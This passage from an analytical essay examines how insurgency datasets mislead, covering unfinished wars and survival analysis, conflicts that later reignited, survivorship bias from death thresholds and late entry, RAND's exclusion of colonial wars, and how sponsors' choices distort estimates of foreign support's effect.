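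A cut-off matters less in a dataset that covers two centuries. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) excludes every conflict still unresolved on 1 January 2006. All the nineteenth-century wars had ended by then, so the exclusion affects only recent wars. If governments tend to win slowly, this makes their recent record look worse than it is. But the paper reports that great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81 percent of cases before the First World War and 40 percent afterwards. For other states, the figures were 80 and 33 percent. Both falls exceed 40 points and began early in the twentieth century, so a cut-off in 2006 cannot explain much of them.

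### Verdicts that later events overturned

The PKK's second war has lasted much longer than its first. *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026), from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the group announced in May 2025 that it would disarm and disband, and that parliament passed a law on its members' return in August 2026. The law lets lower-ranking members who took no part in killings come home from northern Iraq, but it excludes Öcalan and the senior leaders.

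Even now, a coder would have to choose an end date. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reports that the law's measures apply only after the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and given up all its weapons. In late October, parliament had not yet set up the committee that would monitor the process, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament*. If the disarmament goes through, RAND's coding of the war as a government win may turn out to be right, but the war will have lasted about 41 years instead of 15. A coder could also argue for a draw under Lyall and Wilson's rule if the return of PKK members counts as a political concession.

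Uganda's war with the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF) is harder to classify. RAND codes it as a government win that ended in 2000, and credits the government with eight good practices and no bad ones. The ADF is now based in eastern Congo and affiliated with the Islamic State. Ugandan and Congolese troops have been fighting it together since November 2021, according to Xinhua's *At least 30 died in suspected ADF attack in eastern DR Congo* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) describes an attack on 5 November 2026 in which the group killed several dozen villagers, and earlier killings of at least 61 civilians from late May to mid-July. Coding the case as a government win still looks fair if it covers only the struggle over Ugandan territory, but if it covers the armed group, the war moved to Congo and is now in its fifth decade.

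The 30-case study also codes Peru's war with the Maoist group Shining Path as a win for the government, ending in 1992. RAND's other study also says that Peru roundly defeated the group that year, but adds that it re-emerged ten years later because the government had not dealt with the causes of the revolt. The revived group stayed small and never threatened the state as the original had. Zhukov's strict definition requires a check after five years, which on RAND's dating would have missed the revival.

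Governments can also recover from defeats. Armenian separatists held Nagorno-Karabakh when the fighting stopped in 1994, and the 30-case study codes the war as a government loss. Azerbaijan retook much of the lost territory in 2020 and the rest in September 2023, after which almost the entire Armenian population fled. Russia lost its first war in Chechnya in 1996, invaded again in 1999 and regained control.

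At least four of the study's eight government wins look less final today, because the PKK, the ADF, Shining Path and the survivors of the GIA all kept fighting or later resumed. If a win requires that the rebels stop fighting for good, the government success rate falls from 8 in 30 (27 percent) to at most 4 in 30 (13 percent). Counting Nagorno-Karabakh and Chechnya as eventual government wins would raise it to at most 6 in 30 (20 percent).

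The Dupuy Institute found something similar in its own database, where about a third of the 42 counterinsurgent successes failed to bring stability or to last. Removing these leaves about 28 successes in 83 cases and lowers the success rate from 51 to about 34 percent.

The opposite danger is treating a stalled war as finished, as happened with Syria. By 2020 the government had recovered most of the large cities with Russian and Iranian help, and many observers thought Bashar al-Assad had won. In late 2024 rebels advanced from the north-west and took Damascus in under two weeks. A rule that counts a war as over only when deaths fall below a set threshold would have done better than expert judgement here, because deaths never fell that low.

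One response is to study relapse as a separate outcome. In work summarised by the Dupuy Institute, the United Nations economist George Willcoxon examined 109 post-war recoveries since 1970 to find out why up to half of countries return to war between the same opponents within a decade. Each additional soldier per 1,000 people was associated with about a 7 percent lower risk of relapse, and the risk was also lower in countries with more competitive political systems. Income per head made no clear difference. The risk was almost three times as high where foreign troops were present outside a UN mission, though such troops may simply go where peace is least likely to hold.

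### Counting wars that have not ended

Statisticians call a case censored when they know only that it had not ended when last observed. The 16 unfinished wars in Connable and Libicki's table are censored. Dropping them loses information, because a war that has run for thirty years without a winner is evidence about how often wars last that long. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, includes each censored case up to its last observation.

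The basic quantity in survival analysis is the hazard rate. If *n* wars are running at the start of a period and *d* of them end during it, the hazard rate *h* is *d*/*n*. The share of all wars still running at the end of the period is the share running at its start multiplied by (1 − *h*).

A war can end in several ways, and any one of them rules out the others. Researchers call these competing risks and calculate a separate hazard for each. The chance that insurgents have won by a given time is then a running total:

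chance so far = previous chance + (share of wars still running × hazard of insurgent victory)

RAND published the number of wars of each type still active at two-year intervals, which is enough to try this on real data. The table below groups the wars into four-year periods. For simplicity, the calculation treats each censored war as observed to the end of its period.

| Years since start | Running at start | Government wins | Mixed endings | Insurgent wins | Censored | Chance so far of insurgent victory |
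| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | 89 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8% |
| 4–8 | 65 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 15% |
| 8–12 | 52 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| 12–16 | 37 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 26% |
| 16–20 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 28% |

Insurgents won 7 of 89 wars in the first four years, a hazard of 7.9 percent. Twenty wars ended in that period, including those 7, so 69 of 89, or 77.5 percent, had not ended. Four of the 69 were less than four years old when RAND collected the data, so they leave the table without counting as wins or losses, and 65 remain. Insurgents won 6 of these in the next period, a hazard of 9.2 percent. Since only 77.5 percent of wars last that long, the period adds 0.775 × 9.2, or 7.2 percentage points, which brings the running total of insurgent wins to 15 percent.

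After twenty years, insurgents have won 28 percent of wars and governments 25 percent, while 21 percent have had mixed endings and 26 percent are still going. Dropping the 16 censored wars would raise the insurgents' share to 23 of 73, or 32 percent. At forty years, the insurgents' share is 34 percent, compared with 36 percent for concluded wars alone. Censoring therefore changes this table little, although the forty-year figure is uncertain because only six wars are left to observe after year 32.

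A worse mistake is to treat government wins and mixed endings as censored, as though insurgents could still win those wars. That would raise the estimated chance of an insurgent victory within twenty years from 28 to 36 percent.

The method also gives a base rate for a war of a particular age, which is usually what a forecaster needs. Among wars that reach their eighth year, insurgents win about 19 percent by year 20 and governments about 23 percent. At the start of a war, insurgents were slightly more likely than governments to win within twenty years. Each estimate is based on so few wars that I wouldn't rely on the size of either gap.

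Competing risks can also change how we read a predictor. Suppose that in any year governments win 6 percent of the wars still running and insurgents win 3 percent. Insurgents will eventually win a third of the wars. Now suppose that mountainous terrain halves the government's yearly chance of winning to 3 percent and leaves the insurgents' chance unchanged. Insurgents will win half of the wars in the mountains, and the average war there will last about 17 years instead of 11. In a regression on wins and losses, terrain would appear to help insurgents win, but in this example it only makes governments less likely to win in any given year.

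Real data seem to require a competing-risks model. In *When and How the Fighting Stops*, Brandt, Mason and colleagues (2008) fitted one to civil wars that ended in government victory, rebel victory or negotiated settlement. They found that the same predictor can affect a war's length differently depending on how the war ended.

### What survival analysis cannot fix

Survival analysis needs unfinished wars, which the 30-case study and Lyall and Wilson's data exclude. Anyone who wanted to apply it to either would first have to find and code the missing conflicts. There would be many to add today. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, though many would fall short of the 1,000 deaths that most insurgency datasets require.

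The method also assumes that censored wars have the same prospects as earlier wars that had lasted equally long, which may be false. If insurgents today find it easier to raise money or cross borders than those of the 1960s did, older wars are a poor guide to how current ones will end. Splitting the data by type of war or by period helps, but leaves fewer cases in each group.

It also cannot show what would have happened if one kind of ending had been unavailable. Governments might have been about to win the wars that ended in settlements, or those wars might have continued for decades. The observed endings are compatible with both.

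False endings are the hardest problem. In a standard survival model, Turkey's war with the PKK leaves the data in 1999 as a government win, and later events cannot return it. Michael Ward and co-authors argue that researchers should model the start, length and recurrence of wars together, because people deciding whether to fight consider how long the war may last and whether it is likely to restart. Such a model could treat 1999 as the start of a lull, but researchers would still have to decide how many quiet years count as peace.

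## Which conflicts enter the datasets

Sixteen rebel groups formed in Uganda in the decades after its current president seized power in 1986. The Correlates of War list includes one of them, the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), and the Uppsala data include seven. Janet Lewis's *How Insurgency Begins* traces all sixteen and finds that twelve never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two. Most of the groups missing from the lists are absent because they lost quickly. Anyone who calculates a rebel success rate from such a list therefore leaves out many failures, however they code the outcomes.

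### The entry rules

Lyall and Wilson include a war only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, including at least 100 on each side. The political scientist Iris Malone's Armed Groups Dataset has no minimum death toll, so it shows how much a threshold like this can exclude. It covers 1,343 groups active between 1970 and 2012. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, analysed 1,274 of its conflicts, each between one group and one state. Only 260 (20 percent) met Uppsala's criteria, which include 25 battle deaths in a year, and only 78 (6 percent) reached 1,000 deaths in a year. Lyall and Wilson's rule is less strict than this last threshold because it counts deaths over a whole war, but it would still exclude most of the 1,274.

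The requirement of 100 deaths on each side excludes massacres, but it also excludes rebels too weak to kill 100 soldiers.

Lyall and Wilson also require that the rebels fought as guerrillas, but how rebels fight depends partly on how well the war is going for them. RAND's study of 71 insurgencies lists 15 good counterinsurgency practices, one of which is being strong enough to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas. No government in the study won without achieving this by the decisive phase. Lyall and Wilson's entry rule thus resembles one of RAND's predictors of government victory. The rule also excludes rebels who were strong enough to fight in the open from the start, and Balcells and Kalyvas found that rebels do better in conventional wars.

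Arreguín-Toft includes only wars in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. This excludes wars between near equals, where the weaker side presumably had a better chance, so a lower cut-off would probably raise the share of wars that weak actors won.

A conflict that meets every formal criterion can still be left out if its records are too poor to code. Rubin and Malone left out 158 of the 1,432 conflicts in the full dataset because the dataset lacked key information on groups that attacked only outside the target country, for example by bombing its embassies. Small wars in remote places are also likely to have poor records, and rebels who lose in a few weeks leave few documents.

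The datasets have different rules for including conflicts, so their lists overlap only partly. Lyall and Wilson's 286 insurgencies include 76 percent of the cases in the Uppsala and Fearon–Laitin data, but only 45 percent of those in the Correlates of War. Nearly half of the 286 (135, or 47 percent) appear in none of the four lists that Lyall and Wilson drew on.

A low overlap can be harmless when datasets deliberately cover different kinds of war. For example, the Correlates of War project includes civil wars between regular armies, which Lyall and Wilson exclude. The 135 additional cases are more worrying, because they suggest that anyone who relied on the existing lists would have missed almost half of the insurgencies that fit Lyall and Wilson's definition. Some of the gap exists because the Uppsala dataset and Fearon and Laitin's dataset begin only after the Second World War. But since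 one search found that many wars, another might find more.

### Rebellions that failed before anyone counted them

Survivorship bias arises when groups that failed early are missing from the record. Lewis explains that rebel groups are especially likely to be missing because they usually start out small and poorly armed, so even a weak state can destroy them once it finds them. New groups therefore depend on local people keeping quiet. If a few villagers inform the government, the group may disappear before a journalist has heard of it.

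Lewis interviewed former insurgents and counterinsurgents to reconstruct these early stages. In Uganda, only four groups became a serious threat to the government: the LRA, the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF). The other twelve started in similar conditions, and the LRA looked much like them at first, with few weapons and attempts to win villagers over through songs and friendly conversation. It later became notorious for abducting children.

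In addition to studying Uganda, Lewis collected data on 83 armed groups that formed in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. Only 32 percent of them appear in the Uppsala data, according to Haakon Gjerløw's review for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Lewis also examined 189 quantitative articles on the outbreak of internal conflict that ten leading journals published between 2003 and 2019. Of these, 147 used one of four standard datasets, none of which is designed to capture a conflict's first stages.

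The count of failed groups also tends to rise as researchers search more thoroughly. In an early summary of the project, *Insurgency Formation and Civil War Onset*, Malone (2018) counted 963 armed groups for 1970 to 2012 and reported that a quarter of their campaigns became full insurgencies. The later version has 1,343 groups for the same years, and a fifth of the conflicts that Rubin and Malone analysed became civil wars. We would expect this if the groups that failed are the hardest to find, though changes in definition could also explain it.

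Groups that do reach a dataset often enter it late. The Correlates of War project dates the LRA's war from 1993, but the group formed in 1988. *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits?* (2025), an article on how rural rebellions begin, uses Malone's data to show that about 42 percent of the groups that went on to fight large civil wars caused fewer than 25 battle deaths in at least their first year. In Lewis's African data, fewer than a quarter of groups carried out an attack with 25 recorded deaths within a year of forming. Governments and reporters often mistake this early violence for ordinary crime. The Islamist insurgency in northern Mozambique began with months of small, unclaimed attacks, which the government dismissed as the work of criminals.

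The Foundations of Rebel Group Emergence (FORGE) dataset shows these delays because it records when each group started, along with the organisation it came from. According to a Cambridge University Press *Appendix* that lists FORGE groups, the Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia formed in 1976 but did not meet the death threshold until 1989. The gap for the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland was one year. RAND starts the Aceh war in 1976, which makes the war thirteen years longer than if it were counted from the threshold.

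FORGE cannot correct for survivorship bias, though. *Replication Data for When Organizations Rebel* (Braithwaite and Cunningham 2021) describes information on the origins of groups that were already in the Uppsala data. This information can be used to measure how long those groups took to become visible, but not how many similar groups failed before they did.

Late entry also affects the survival analysis of Connable and Libicki's 89 wars, in which governments won only eight wars in the first four years. The twelve Ugandan groups that failed within weeks would count as very early government victories, but judging by Lewis's account of how little violence they managed, none of their conflicts came near 1,000 deaths. The analysis therefore understates how often governments win early, and adjusting for unfinished wars cannot fix this because the missing cases were never included.

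### Correcting the success rate

The size of the bias depends on how much more likely a dataset is to record a success than a failure. Suppose that *N* groups take up arms and a share *p* of them succeed. If the dataset records a share *r*₁ of the successes and a share *r*₀ of the failures, it will contain *Npr*₁ successes and *N*(1 − *p*)*r*₀ failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of success in the data:

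observed odds = true odds × (*r*₁ / *r*₀)

If 10 of 100 groups succeed and 90 fail, but researchers record every success and only one failure in five, their dataset will contain 10 successes and 18 failures. The success rate will appear to be 36 percent (10 out of 28), when it is really 10 percent.

| Successes recorded | Failures recorded | Apparent success rate when the true rate is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
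| all | all | 10% |
| all | half | 18% |
| all | one in five | 36% |
| all | one in ten | 53% |
| half | one in five | 22% |
| one in five | one in five | 10% |

In the last row, the researchers miss four cases out of five and still get the right answer, because they miss successes and failures equally often. So even if many wars are missing, we need some reason to think they ended differently from the recorded ones before we can conclude that a base rate is wrong.

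Death thresholds also exclude some successes. A government may end a conflict by making concessions after a few attacks, or collapse when the first rebels approach the capital, before 1,000 people have died. But Lewis's evidence suggests that early failure is much more common than early success, at least in the places she studied.

Uganda provides a rough check on the formula if we count becoming a serious threat as success. Four of the sixteen groups did so, a true rate of 25 percent. If Uppsala's seven groups include all four, the data contain every success but only 3 of the 12 failures, or a quarter of them. The formula then multiplies the true odds of 1:3 by four, giving 4:3, which matches the rate of 4 in 7, or 57 percent, in the data. The missing failures don't inflate the rate of outright victory, which is zero on either list because none of the sixteen groups took power.

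The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the true rate of insurgent victory from the recorded one. Insurgents won 26 of the 73 concluded wars in Connable and Libicki's table, or odds of 26 to 47. If rebel victories were twice as likely as other endings to enter the table, the corrected rate would be 22 percent instead of 36, and if they were five times as likely, it would be 10 percent. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it surely varies by region and period.

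Even without these corrections, the 36 percent figure can fairly be defended as an estimate for wars that have already killed 1,000 people. On the definition used here, an insurgency is a protracted struggle, and a dozen men whom the police arrest in their second week have not fought one. But the figure does not help someone estimate the chances of a group that has just formed, because they cannot tell whether it will reach 1,000 deaths, and on Rubin and Malone's figures most groups won't.

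### How a threshold distorts the predictors

A group needs some kind of strength for its conflict to pass a dataset's death threshold, and this can mislead researchers studying what made the successful groups strong.

Ethnicity is Lewis's main example. She argues that rebel groups form both in areas where one ethnic group dominates and in mixed areas, but mostly survive in the first kind. Where people belong to the same kinship networks, rumours that favour the rebels spread more easily and fewer people inform on them. Suppose that 20 rebel groups form in each kind of area, but only 10 in the areas with one dominant ethnic group and 2 in the mixed areas survive long enough for a dataset to include them. A researcher might conclude that rebellions start five times as often where one ethnic group dominates, although they start equally often in both kinds of area and only their survival rates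 differ.

In another article, *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, Lewis applies this to the well-known argument that ethnic marginalisation causes rebellion. She finds that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when Ugandan rebel groups first formed but mattered later. Standard datasets would not distinguish these two stages, because they start recording when the second is already under way.

A threshold can also hide an effect. In Rubin and Malone's data, 169 of the 328 groups with a foreign sponsor crossed the 25-death line (52 percent), compared with 91 of the 946 without one (10 percent). Sponsors may choose groups that were likely to escalate anyway, but the threshold changes the comparison whether or not they do. Sponsored groups are 26 percent of all the groups in the analysis but 65 percent of those above the threshold, and the 91 groups that crossed without a sponsor probably had some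 other advantage.

An invented example with 400 rebel groups shows how this affects an estimate. Half the groups have a sponsor and half have popular support, and the two are unrelated, so each combination has 100 groups. A group with neither advantage wins 10 percent of the time, a group with one wins 30 percent, and a group with both wins 50 percent. Groups with neither advantage never kill enough people to enter the dataset.

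| | Chance of winning with a sponsor | Chance of winning without a sponsor | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 400 groups | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| The 300 groups in the dataset | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The threshold has removed half of the apparent benefit of sponsorship, because sponsored groups of every kind are now compared with unsponsored groups that all have popular support, which makes them unusually strong in that respect. It also creates the false impression that foreign money reduces rebels' support among their own people, since every group without a sponsor in the dataset is popular, compared with only half of those with one.

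A researcher with a good measure of popularity could recover the 20 points by comparing only popular groups. But popularity is hard to measure, and groups may pass the threshold because of other strengths that the dataset doesn't record, such as a talented commander. The bias can also be in the opposite direction if a threshold removes many weak groups that had sponsors.

Evidence on how rebels prepare needs similar care. Blaxland (2018), in *Insurgents, Incubation, and Survival*, measured how long 120 insurgent groups had organised before large-scale fighting began. Nearly half had taken a year or less, and 34 had taken three weeks or less. Groups that prepared for longer fought longer wars, and Blaxland concludes that preparation helps rebels survive. This is plausible, and his case studies support it, but a study of how long wars last can include only groups that got as far as a war. Groups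 have to stay hidden while they prepare. If the police caught many groups during long preparations, those that remained would be unusually good at secrecy, which would also help them survive the war. The data would then understate the risk of preparing for a long time.

### Governments that rebels never challenge

Selection also affects which governments appear in the data. Researchers have not settled whether democracies are better or worse at counterinsurgency. In *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, Getmansky (2013) suggests that this may be because they studied only governments that faced a rebellion.

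Her analogy is a trial that gives vitamin C to patients already in hospital with flu. If the vitamin made no difference to deaths, it could still be useful, because it might stop other people from catching flu or becoming ill enough to go to hospital. Similarly, democracy might prevent insurgencies or keep them small, and a study of large wars would miss this.

Getmansky therefore built a table with a row for each year from 1950 to 2007 in every country of more than a million people, including the peaceful years. She used Uppsala's 25-death threshold to catch smaller conflicts. She then matched democracies with non-democracies that were similar in income, urbanisation, oil production, ethnic make-up and other respects, and compared how often insurgencies broke out and how often the government won.

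Her clearest result concerns the size of a government's "winning coalition", the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Leaders with large coalitions tend to provide public goods such as roads and schools, because paying off each supporter would cost too much. Countries with large coalitions were about half as likely to see an insurgency begin in a given year (ratio 0.51, 95 percent interval 0.3 to 0.8). The absolute difference was 1.7 percentage points, which implies a yearly risk of roughly 1.8 percent with a large coalition and 3.5 percent without one. Among governments that did face an insurgency, neither coalition size nor the country's general level of democracy was clearly associated with victory after matching.

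Selection of this kind could hide a difference in skill between autocracies and democracies. Suppose that 100 groups consider rebelling against autocracies and 100 against democracies, and that in each case 60 are weak and 40 are strong. Every group facing an autocracy rebels, and the autocracies defeat 80 percent of the weak groups and 30 percent of the strong ones, which gives them 48 + 12 = 60 victories in 100 wars. The democracies are more formidable, so the weak groups do not rebel against them. The democracies defeat 24 of the 40 strong groups, or 60 percent. Both kinds of government therefore win 60 percent of their wars, although the democracies defeat strong groups twice as often as the autocracies do.

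Getmansky's results are compatible with this explanation but do not establish it. Public goods might prevent rebellions by giving people less to complain about, in which case democracies could have fewer insurgencies without being any better at fighting them. Her theory also assumes that both sides judge their chances fairly well before they start, and the many Ugandan groups that lasted only a few weeks suggest that rebels often do not. Matching narrows the result further because, on the general measure of democracy, it excludes the United States and most years for China and the Soviet Union, which have no close counterpart of the opposite type. Before matching, that measure had no significant association with the outbreak of insurgency.

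### Removing wars "against the tide of history"

Researchers sometimes remove cases after collecting them. RAND's larger study began with 71 insurgencies. *Paths to victory*, Christopher Paul's short article on the project, calls them "perfectly representative" of modern insurgency, but Paul and his colleagues left 12 of them out of the statistical tests.

RAND explains that one of the 12 cases it removed had an indeterminate outcome, and that in the others the counterinsurgents were fighting "against the tide of history". In RAND's view, the end of colonialism and of apartheid decided these wars, so how well the government fought made little difference. Comparing the study's list of cases with its map of the remaining 59 shows that it removed the wars against colonial or white minority rule in Palestine, Indochina, Kenya, Algeria, Cyprus, Namibia, South Africa, Angola, Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique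 and Rhodesia. It also removed the Colombian civil war known as La Violencia, which is presumably the indeterminate case.

Excluding wars like the one in Angola makes sense if the aim is to find out which counterinsurgency practices work. If Portugal was going to leave whatever its army did, the war provides little evidence about the army's methods, and including it would make good methods look less useful than they are.

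This rule is a problem because RAND judged what had decided these wars after they were over. Malaya was also a British colony and became independent during the emergency, but RAND keeps it in the analysis as a government win. RAND could reply that Britain had already accepted Malayan independence, so it was not resisting the tide. But then conceding independence helps explain the victory, and France could have made the same concession in Algeria. The rule did not remove only colonial defeats, since it also removed Kenya, where Britain had suppressed the revolt before it left.

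The exclusion also removes possible counterexamples. RAND's main finding is that governments with more good practices than bad ones win. A government that fought competently and still lost would be evidence against this, and Connable and Libicki think this happened in Algeria and elsewhere. If RAND sets such cases aside because something other than the fighting decided them, the remaining cases will tend to be ones in which the fighting mattered.

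Governments lost 31 of the 59 wars in the tests, a base rate of 53 percent. Adding the 11 colonial and apartheid cases would raise it to 60 percent (42 of 70) if they all count as government losses. Connable and Libicki coded Kenya as a government win, and keeping that coding would lower the figure by only one point.

Another researcher could have identified a different tide. The collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia also left new or weakened governments facing separatists and other armed opponents, but RAND kept those wars. Removing five of the losses, in Tajikistan, Bosnia, Abkhazia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Chechnya, would change the governments' record from 28 wins and 31 losses to 28 wins and 26 losses. Someone trying to forecast a current war must also recognise a tide while it is still under way.

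### One country with several wars

The number of cases per country also affects the results. Besides the three Afghan wars, RAND's 59 cases include two each in Cambodia, Nicaragua and the former Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. The government side lost all nine. If the wars in each of these four countries were counted as a single government loss, total losses would fall from 31 to 26 and the loss rate from 53 to 48 percent.

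Splitting a conflict into separate wars tends to add government losses. When rebels overthrow a government, they become the new incumbent, so any further fighting has different sides and looks like a new war. When a government wins and the same rebels return a few years later, a coder may treat the second round as part of the first. A country where successive governments fall can therefore contribute several government losses, while one whose government survives repeated revolts by the same group may contribute one win.

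Splitting can still be right. The Afghan governments that fell in 1992 and 1996 were different, and in a study of how often governments survive insurgencies, each fall is a separate event. But the three wars shared terrain, many commanders and a long history of foreign interference. Nine rows from four countries therefore contain less information than nine wars in nine countries, and a confidence interval that treats the rows as independent will be too narrow.

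Counting each armed group separately has the opposite effect. Uganda's government faced sixteen groups after 1986 and none of them took power, so a dataset with a row for each group could record up to sixteen government successes. The Correlates of War lists only the LRA, so it records at most one.

### Missing nineteenth-century wars

In Lyall and Wilson's data, governments' success rate fell from about 81 percent before the First World War to about 40 percent afterwards. Records of small nineteenth-century revolts are patchy, but Lyall and Wilson argue that the missing revolts were probably ones that an army crushed quickly, so including them would raise the early success rate and make the drop larger.

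The reply is correct if the missing wars are mostly from the nineteenth century. Suppose Lyall and Wilson recorded every government loss before 1914 but only one in five government wins. Counting the missing wins would raise the early success rate from 81 to 96 percent, and the fall after the First World War would grow from 41 to 56 percentage points.

Lewis's work shows that modern lists also miss rebels who were quickly defeated. If the same one-in-five rule applies to both periods, the modern rate of government victory rises from 40 to 77 percent, and the decline from the earlier period shrinks to 19 percentage points. The odds of government victory would still be about 6.4 times as high in the earlier period, because the correction multiplies the odds in both periods by five. Under this assumption, the missing cases exaggerate the decline in percentage points but don't change it in odds.

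The decline would disappear only if the modern data were 6.4 times worse than the older data at recording government wins relative to losses. That seems unlikely, since newspapers, human rights groups and researchers have watched recent conflicts far more closely than anyone watched most colonial frontiers. Some unrecorded nineteenth-century wars may also have been government losses, for instance where local fighters drove off a small expedition, and including them would lower the early rate of government wins. Societies that an invader destroyed outright may not appear as insurgencies, and this gap matters for any comparison with an AI.

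The trend is therefore fairly reliable, but the same argument does not support the base rate. If governments won 77 percent of modern wars instead of 40, their opponents avoided defeat in fewer than one war in four, not the three in five implied by the published figure. Lyall and Wilson concede in their reply that the missing cases are mostly government victories, and adding any of those victories that belong in the table would lower the insurgents' success rate.

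## Why sanctuary and sponsorship are hard to credit with victory

Among the wars in the datasets, insurgents with foreign help win more often than those without it. Lyall and Wilson score each insurgency's outside support from 0 to 2, combining material aid with sanctuary. In their full model, built mainly to test whether mechanised armies do worse against guerrillas, the coefficient on this score is −0.84. The model predicts incumbent success, so a negative coefficient means incumbents do worse when the rebels have more support.

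Each point on the scale multiplies the incumbent's odds by *e* to the power −0.84, or 0.43, and two points multiply them by 0.19. An incumbent with a 60 percent chance of beating unsupported rebels would have a 39 percent chance at a score of 1 and 22 percent at a score of 2.

For the wars of 1918 to 2005, Lyall and Wilson estimate that support lowers the incumbent's chance of winning by 87 percent in relative terms, so a 40 percent chance would become about 5 percent. A coefficient of −0.84 cannot produce a fall this large, because two points on the scale lower the chance by at most 81 percent. The 87 percent presumably comes from a separate model of the later wars, in which the coefficient would have to be −1.02 or more negative.

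The confidence interval around that estimate extends below −100 percent, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 percent. Such an interval can arise when researchers simulate a model many times and divide every simulated fall by the same average starting probability. If that average is 30 percent, a simulation that starts at 40 percent and ends at 4 percent falls by 36 points, which is recorded as a 120 percent fall. The impossible values are an artefact, but an interval that wide also means the size of the fall is very uncertain, so it would be unwise to quote the 87 percent figure without the interval.

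### The counts behind the finding

In RAND's 89-case study, Connable and Libicki separate sanctuary from other kinds of support. They call sanctuary voluntary if the host state offered or tolerated it, and involuntary if the host did not want the rebels but could not remove them. Tajikistan is an example of an unwilling host. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, by Byman, Chalk and colleagues, reports that the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan had a haven there because the Tajik government did not control its own borders.

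| Sanctuary | Government wins | Mixed | Insurgent wins | Ongoing | Insurgent share of wars with a winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3/16 = 19% |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3/6 = 50% |
| Voluntary | 12 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20/32 = 63% |

The odds of an insurgent victory were 20 to 12 with a voluntary sanctuary and 3 to 13 with no sanctuary, an odds ratio of 7.2. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.7 to 31, mostly because insurgents with no sanctuary won only three wars.

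Insurgents with an involuntary sanctuary won 3 of their 10 concluded wars, slightly below the 36 percent for all concluded wars. Connable and Libicki take this as a hint that a sanctuary matters less as a safe place than as a sign of wider help from the host. Consistent with this, eight of the 14 insurgencies with involuntary sanctuaries had little or no outside support. But the pattern is based on very few wars, and it is hard to tell a host that tolerates rebels from one that fails to remove them. If the coders had classed three of the 20 insurgent victories with a voluntary sanctuary as involuntary cases, insurgents would have won 46 percent of concluded wars with an involuntary sanctuary and 44 percent with a voluntary one.

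The contrast for sponsorship is about as large, with an odds ratio of 8 between insurgents who kept a state sponsor and those whose sponsor withdrew completely.

Insurgents with no outside help rarely won in Connable and Libicki's data, but the study reports their record inconsistently. It gives three wins in 18 wars, then a win-loss record of 3:18, and elsewhere a single success. The success rate is 17 percent on the first version and 14 percent on the second, and it would be lower still on the third.

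### How sponsors choose

A predictor is endogenous when the outcome affects it or a third factor affects both, so its correlation with the outcome does not measure its effect. Foreign support is likely to be endogenous, because states assess a war before deciding whom to help.

Many sponsors prefer rebels who already look capable. Rubin and Malone recount that when the Carter administration was deciding which Afghan groups to back against the Soviet-supported government, its analysts favoured those with a record of military success. Sponsors have good reason to be selective, because weak clients waste money and a group that fails may still provoke the target state into retaliating.

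This alone can produce the standard finding. Suppose there are 100 strong rebel groups, which win 50 percent of the time, and 100 weak ones, which win 10 percent of the time. Foreign support doesn't change either rate. Sponsors back 80 of the strong groups and 20 of the weak.

| | With a sponsor | Wins | Without a sponsor | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong groups | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
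| Weak groups | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| All groups | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Sponsored groups win 42 percent of their wars and unsponsored groups win 18 percent, an odds ratio of 3.3, even though sponsorship had no effect on who won. The gap would disappear if a researcher compared groups of equal strength.

Adjusting for strength requires knowing which groups were strong. Suppose the researcher's measure of strength is right for 80 percent of each kind of group. Sponsored groups still seem to do better. Among groups labelled strong, 48 percent of the sponsored ones win, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among those labelled weak, the figures are 30 and 12 percent. Controlling for a fairly good measure of strength has reduced a false effect of 24 points to about 18.

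Sponsors also step in to save rebels who are losing. The royalists in North Yemen faced a republican government backed by a large Egyptian force. Saudi Arabia at first refused their pleas for military aid, but it began sending money in April 1963, after Egyptian aircraft had struck across its border. Connable and Libicki credit that money with helping the royalists fight to a standstill. Its effect is the difference between that standstill and what would have happened without it, and the royalists might well have been crushed. Connable and Libicki's table counts the war as a mixed ending, so a comparison of wins and losses would not show this effect.

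When sponsors rescue weak groups, the estimate is pushed in the opposite direction. If sponsors back 20 of the strong groups and 80 of the weak ones in the same set of 200, and support raises each sponsored group's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, sponsored groups win 38 percent of the time and unsponsored groups win 42 percent. Support then appears slightly harmful, even though it helps every group that receives it.

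Both kinds of sponsor exist, so the raw comparison could overstate or understate the effect of sponsorship. The two biases would cancel only if the sponsors happened to be mixed in the right proportions, which is not safe to assume.

### When the fighting brings or ends the support

Rebels can also find a sponsor after they start winning battles. France allied with the American revolutionaries after their victory at Saratoga. A table with one row per war and a column for foreign support would show a rebel victory with a sponsor, but not that the alliance followed a battlefield success.

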